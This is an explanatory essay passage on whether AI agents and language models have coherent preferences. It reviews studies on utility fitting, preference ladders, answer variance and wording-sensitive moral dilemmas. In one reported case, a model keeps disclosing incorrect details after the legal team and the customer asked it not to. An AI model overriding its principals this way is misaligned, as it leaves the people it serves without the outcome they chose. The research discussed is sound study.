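Brown and Young tested whether each agent's choices fitted together by giving each object a single score for that agent. In their model, the chance that the agent picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores. If A's score is 1 above B's, the agent should pick A 73% of the time. If B's score is also 1 above C's, the agent should pick A over C 88% of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object the agent would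 choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

The scores also reflected each agent's history. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and an agent that had learned a second goal often kept some attraction to the features of its first. That doesn't make it incoherent, just as Ruth isn't incoherent for liking both good bread and a free morning. But the result doesn't show that the agents avoid waste, because Brown and Young recorded where an agent ended up and not how directly it got there. An agent that chose the same object every time could still have wandered in circles on the way.

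Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied a similar method to 23 language models, 18 with openly available weights and 5 proprietary, including GPT-4o. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two events at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as undecided. They then fitted a utility function in which each event's score could vary around an average, to allow for different answers to the same question.

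Larger models did better on several measures:

- One utility function predicted more of their choices.
- They had fewer circular preferences. For the largest models, under 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a circle, when tossing a coin for each answer would give 25%.
- The score they gave a gamble was closer to the average score of its possible results.
- In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they more often named the option with their highest score. The largest did so over 60% of the time.

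These tests measure fit and don't show whether a model chooses dominated options. Neither the parrot nor the property right is better than the other in every respect, so a model can't undercut itself by choosing either. The format also makes preferential gaps hard to detect, because a model with no preference must still answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat firmer answers as a sign that larger models have more complete preferences, but a model could also answer firmly out of habit when it has no preference, just as Ines could have always named Lisbon while keeping her preferential gaps.

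Preferences can also fit a mathematical model well and still lead an agent to reverse its plans later. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years away. GPT-4o's answers closely matched a *hyperbolic* curve, on which value falls quickly over the first months of delay and then more slowly. The curve fitted larger models' answers better than smaller models'. Suppose such a curve divides the value of a payment n months away by 1 + 0.1n. An agent with this curve prefers $1,000 today to $1,080 next month, which is worth only $982 to it. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months, worth $470, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth $455. If it uses the same curve a year later, it will reverse its choice, as people with present bias do. The researchers didn't test any model on such a sequence of choices, so we don't know whether GPT-4o would have changed its plan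 or paid to do so.

### Making the better option better still

If a model really prefers one thing to another, improving the first shouldn't reverse that preference. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this idea to test whether the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found extend to new cases. They took statements from the earlier study and changed one feature of each to write a "ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best. A ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They had another language model check 146 ladders and kept the 100 that passed.

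They then compared every rung with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times for each pair. A coherent model should choose a higher rung over any given statement at least as often as it chooses a lower rung over that statement. Suppose instead that it prefers a fair generator to a parrot, the parrot to a good generator, and the good generator to the fair one. These preferences go in a circle, like the pizza diner's, and a trader might be able to exploit them.

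Across 16 set-ups, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-rung sequences never went down. When Ajayi and colleagues asked the models to compare two rungs of the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one about 97% of the time, so most failures didn't come from confusion about which rung was better.

The gap between this result and the earlier one is smaller than it looks. A sequence fails if it dips at any of its six steps, so an independent chance of a dip of about 8% at each step would be enough to lower the pass rate to 59.5%. The steps are also small by design, whereas a random triple of events is likely to include options that are far apart and easy to rank. The models generally tended to choose the higher rungs, and most of the sequences rose significantly overall. This suggests that the models do have preferences, but rough ones that become unreliable over small differences.

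Six of the models took the test both with and without *reasoning*, in which a model writes out a chain of thought before it answers:

| Model | Sequences with no dip, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Sequences with a clear trend, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
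| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning reduced dips in five of the six, and GPT-5.4-Nano with reasoning did better than the full GPT-5.4 without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. But with reasoning, the share of sequences with a clear upward trend fell in all six. A flat sequence also has no dips, so a model can pass by choosing the parrot over every generator. That may be its real preference, but we learn little from it about whether the model responds sensibly to improvements. Opus 4.6 had the best score for avoiding dips, and its sequences were notably flat. So some of the gain from reasoning may come from models giving firmer answers regardless of the rung, rather than from ordering the rungs better.

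The models did worst on religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in their training data. This is plausible, but the religion result comes from one ladder and the personal freedom result from three.

### The same question asked again

Instead of changing the options from question to question, we can also ask a model the same question many times and see whether its answers differ. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's errors into *bias*, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and *variance*, which is how much its answers spread around that average. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

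Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and four models each answer it many times:

| Answers | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 5 or 9, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 8 or 10, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The last model has less bias and less variance than the third, but a higher incoherence score, because its bias shrank more. A rising score therefore doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic. An agent can also have a low score and still undercut itself. If Ben took the bus to the market every week and wasted £3 each time, his error would be perfectly regular, and he would score 0%.

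Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, and the models usually attempted each question at least 30 times. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into shorter and longer ones. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although their accuracy was about the same.

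This result need not conflict with the finding that reasoning helps, because the two studies compare different things. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on or off, while here a model that was already reasoning happened to go on for longer. When Hägele and colleagues told the models to reason more, the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model may reason for longer because it has got lost, so the extra reasoning didn't necessarily cause the trouble.

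Answers can also change when only the wording does. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models three dilemmas in which they acted as an agent for a company:

- A chemical plant has a leak, and the agent can step in at once or wait for legal review as instructed.
- An elderly customer seems confused, and the agent can recommend a dearer service or leave her plan alone.
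- A customer of a financial firm asks how it uses her data, and the agent can answer or send her a link to the privacy policy.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM 5.1, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2512 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each dilemma came in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, with 100 runs of each combination. Changing the wording often changed the choice, even though the morally relevant facts stayed the same. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one of the actions 99 percentage points more often under one wording than under another. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points between wordings in at least one dilemma.

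Each of these choices is defensible alone, since the dilemmas have no clear right answer, but together they can still serve an agent's goals worse than other choices would have. Suppose a model recommends an expensive upgrade to one customer because of how a message is phrased, and doesn't recommend a cheap one to a similar customer. If it had done the reverse, it would have made just as many sales at less cost to its customers. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, in that it recommended the upgrade more often at the highest of the five prices than at the second highest. If its goals were to make sales and save customers money, it could have made as many sales and saved customers more. If it also wanted revenue for the company, the more expensive sales would have served that goal better. Libert and colleagues score how steady the choices are and whether they change in one direction as the stakes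 rise, but they don't calculate losses of this kind.

### An option that nobody wanted

Libert and colleagues come closest to testing AI systems for dominance itself. They added facts to each dilemma so that everyone affected preferred the same action and everyone in authority permitted it. In the data dilemma, for example, the customer might cite a law that entitles her to an answer. In the opposite version, the company's internal documents contain errors, and only the link leads to correct information. They ran each model 1,000 times per dilemma, with the facts favoring each action in half of the runs, so a model that always did the same thing would be right 50% of the time.

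GPT-5.4 was right in nearly every run of the data dilemma, although it had been among the least steady models when the same dilemma had no clear answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in only about 71% of those runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in about 63% of the runs with the elderly customer. So a model that does well in one setting can often choose an option in another that everyone involved likes less.

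The reasons differ by model. Mistral, GLM and Llama had chosen almost at random in the original data dilemma and often failed to identify when the new facts had settled it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had consistently chosen disclosure and continued to do so. In some transcripts, it insisted on giving details after the legal team had told it the documents were wrong and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online.

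Whether Claude undercut its own goals depends on what those goals were. If it wanted only to do what the customer and the company asked, disclosure was worse on both counts. If it also valued openness for its own sake, it had a reason to disclose, just as honesty gave Bob a reason to accept less for his car. That defence looks weak here, because passing on incorrect details does little for openness. But Libert and colleagues judge the options by what other people want, so a model could fail their test without undercutting its own goals.

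None of these five AI studies gives a model several goals, confirms that it has them, and then offers it an option that is worse than another for every goal. None of them includes a pair of linked offers like Nadia's, each acceptable alone but worse together than refusing both. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often any of these models undercuts its own goals, let alone how often newer models do.

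### Does capability bring coherence?

People who worry about advanced AI often assume that more capable systems will also be more coherent. Sceptics reply that capability and coherence don't always go together in people. The ways people get more done, such as earning money, studying and making useful friends, differ from the ways they might bring their desires into harmony, such as taking a long walk to think about them. Sceptics add that training leaves both children and language models with habits that needn't fit together. The usual answer is that long and complicated tasks require coherence, because a system that keeps undoing its own work will never finish.

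The studies that compare more and less capable choosers give mixed results:

| Study | Comparison | What happened with greater capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 language models | One utility function fitted better, with fewer circles |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Three versions of GPT-5.4 | The middle version had the fewest dips, with or without reasoning |
| Hägele and colleagues | Qwen3 models of different sizes | Variance's share of error fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest |

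The results are compatible if scale helps most when models are still weak. A very weak model may answer by position or at random because it can't follow the question, so it has few preferences for a utility function to fit. Once a model understands the options, making it larger may do less to remove the remaining contradictions. Ajayi and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without reasoning, had about as few dips as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. They also note that developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

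The maze agents are also evidence against a close link. They could do little except walk towards coloured shapes, yet one score per object predicted most of their choices. A simple agent may be easy to describe with a single utility function because it has few ways to contradict itself.

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that the failures of very capable systems will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their data only partly support this. On the hardest questions, the larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and the rise in the share of error due to variance was noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks got closer to that point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. This supports the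 claim that a system can learn what to aim for sooner than it learns to aim steadily, though the task was far simpler than the tasks companies give AI agents.

The argument from long tasks may survive these results if it applies to whole processes instead of single models, a version the sceptics themselves find more plausible. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging 32 answers therefore leaves about a thirty-second of the variance. A company could get steady results from an unsteady model in this way, as long as it can collect all the answers before acting on any of them, for example by sending the email or selling the monitor.
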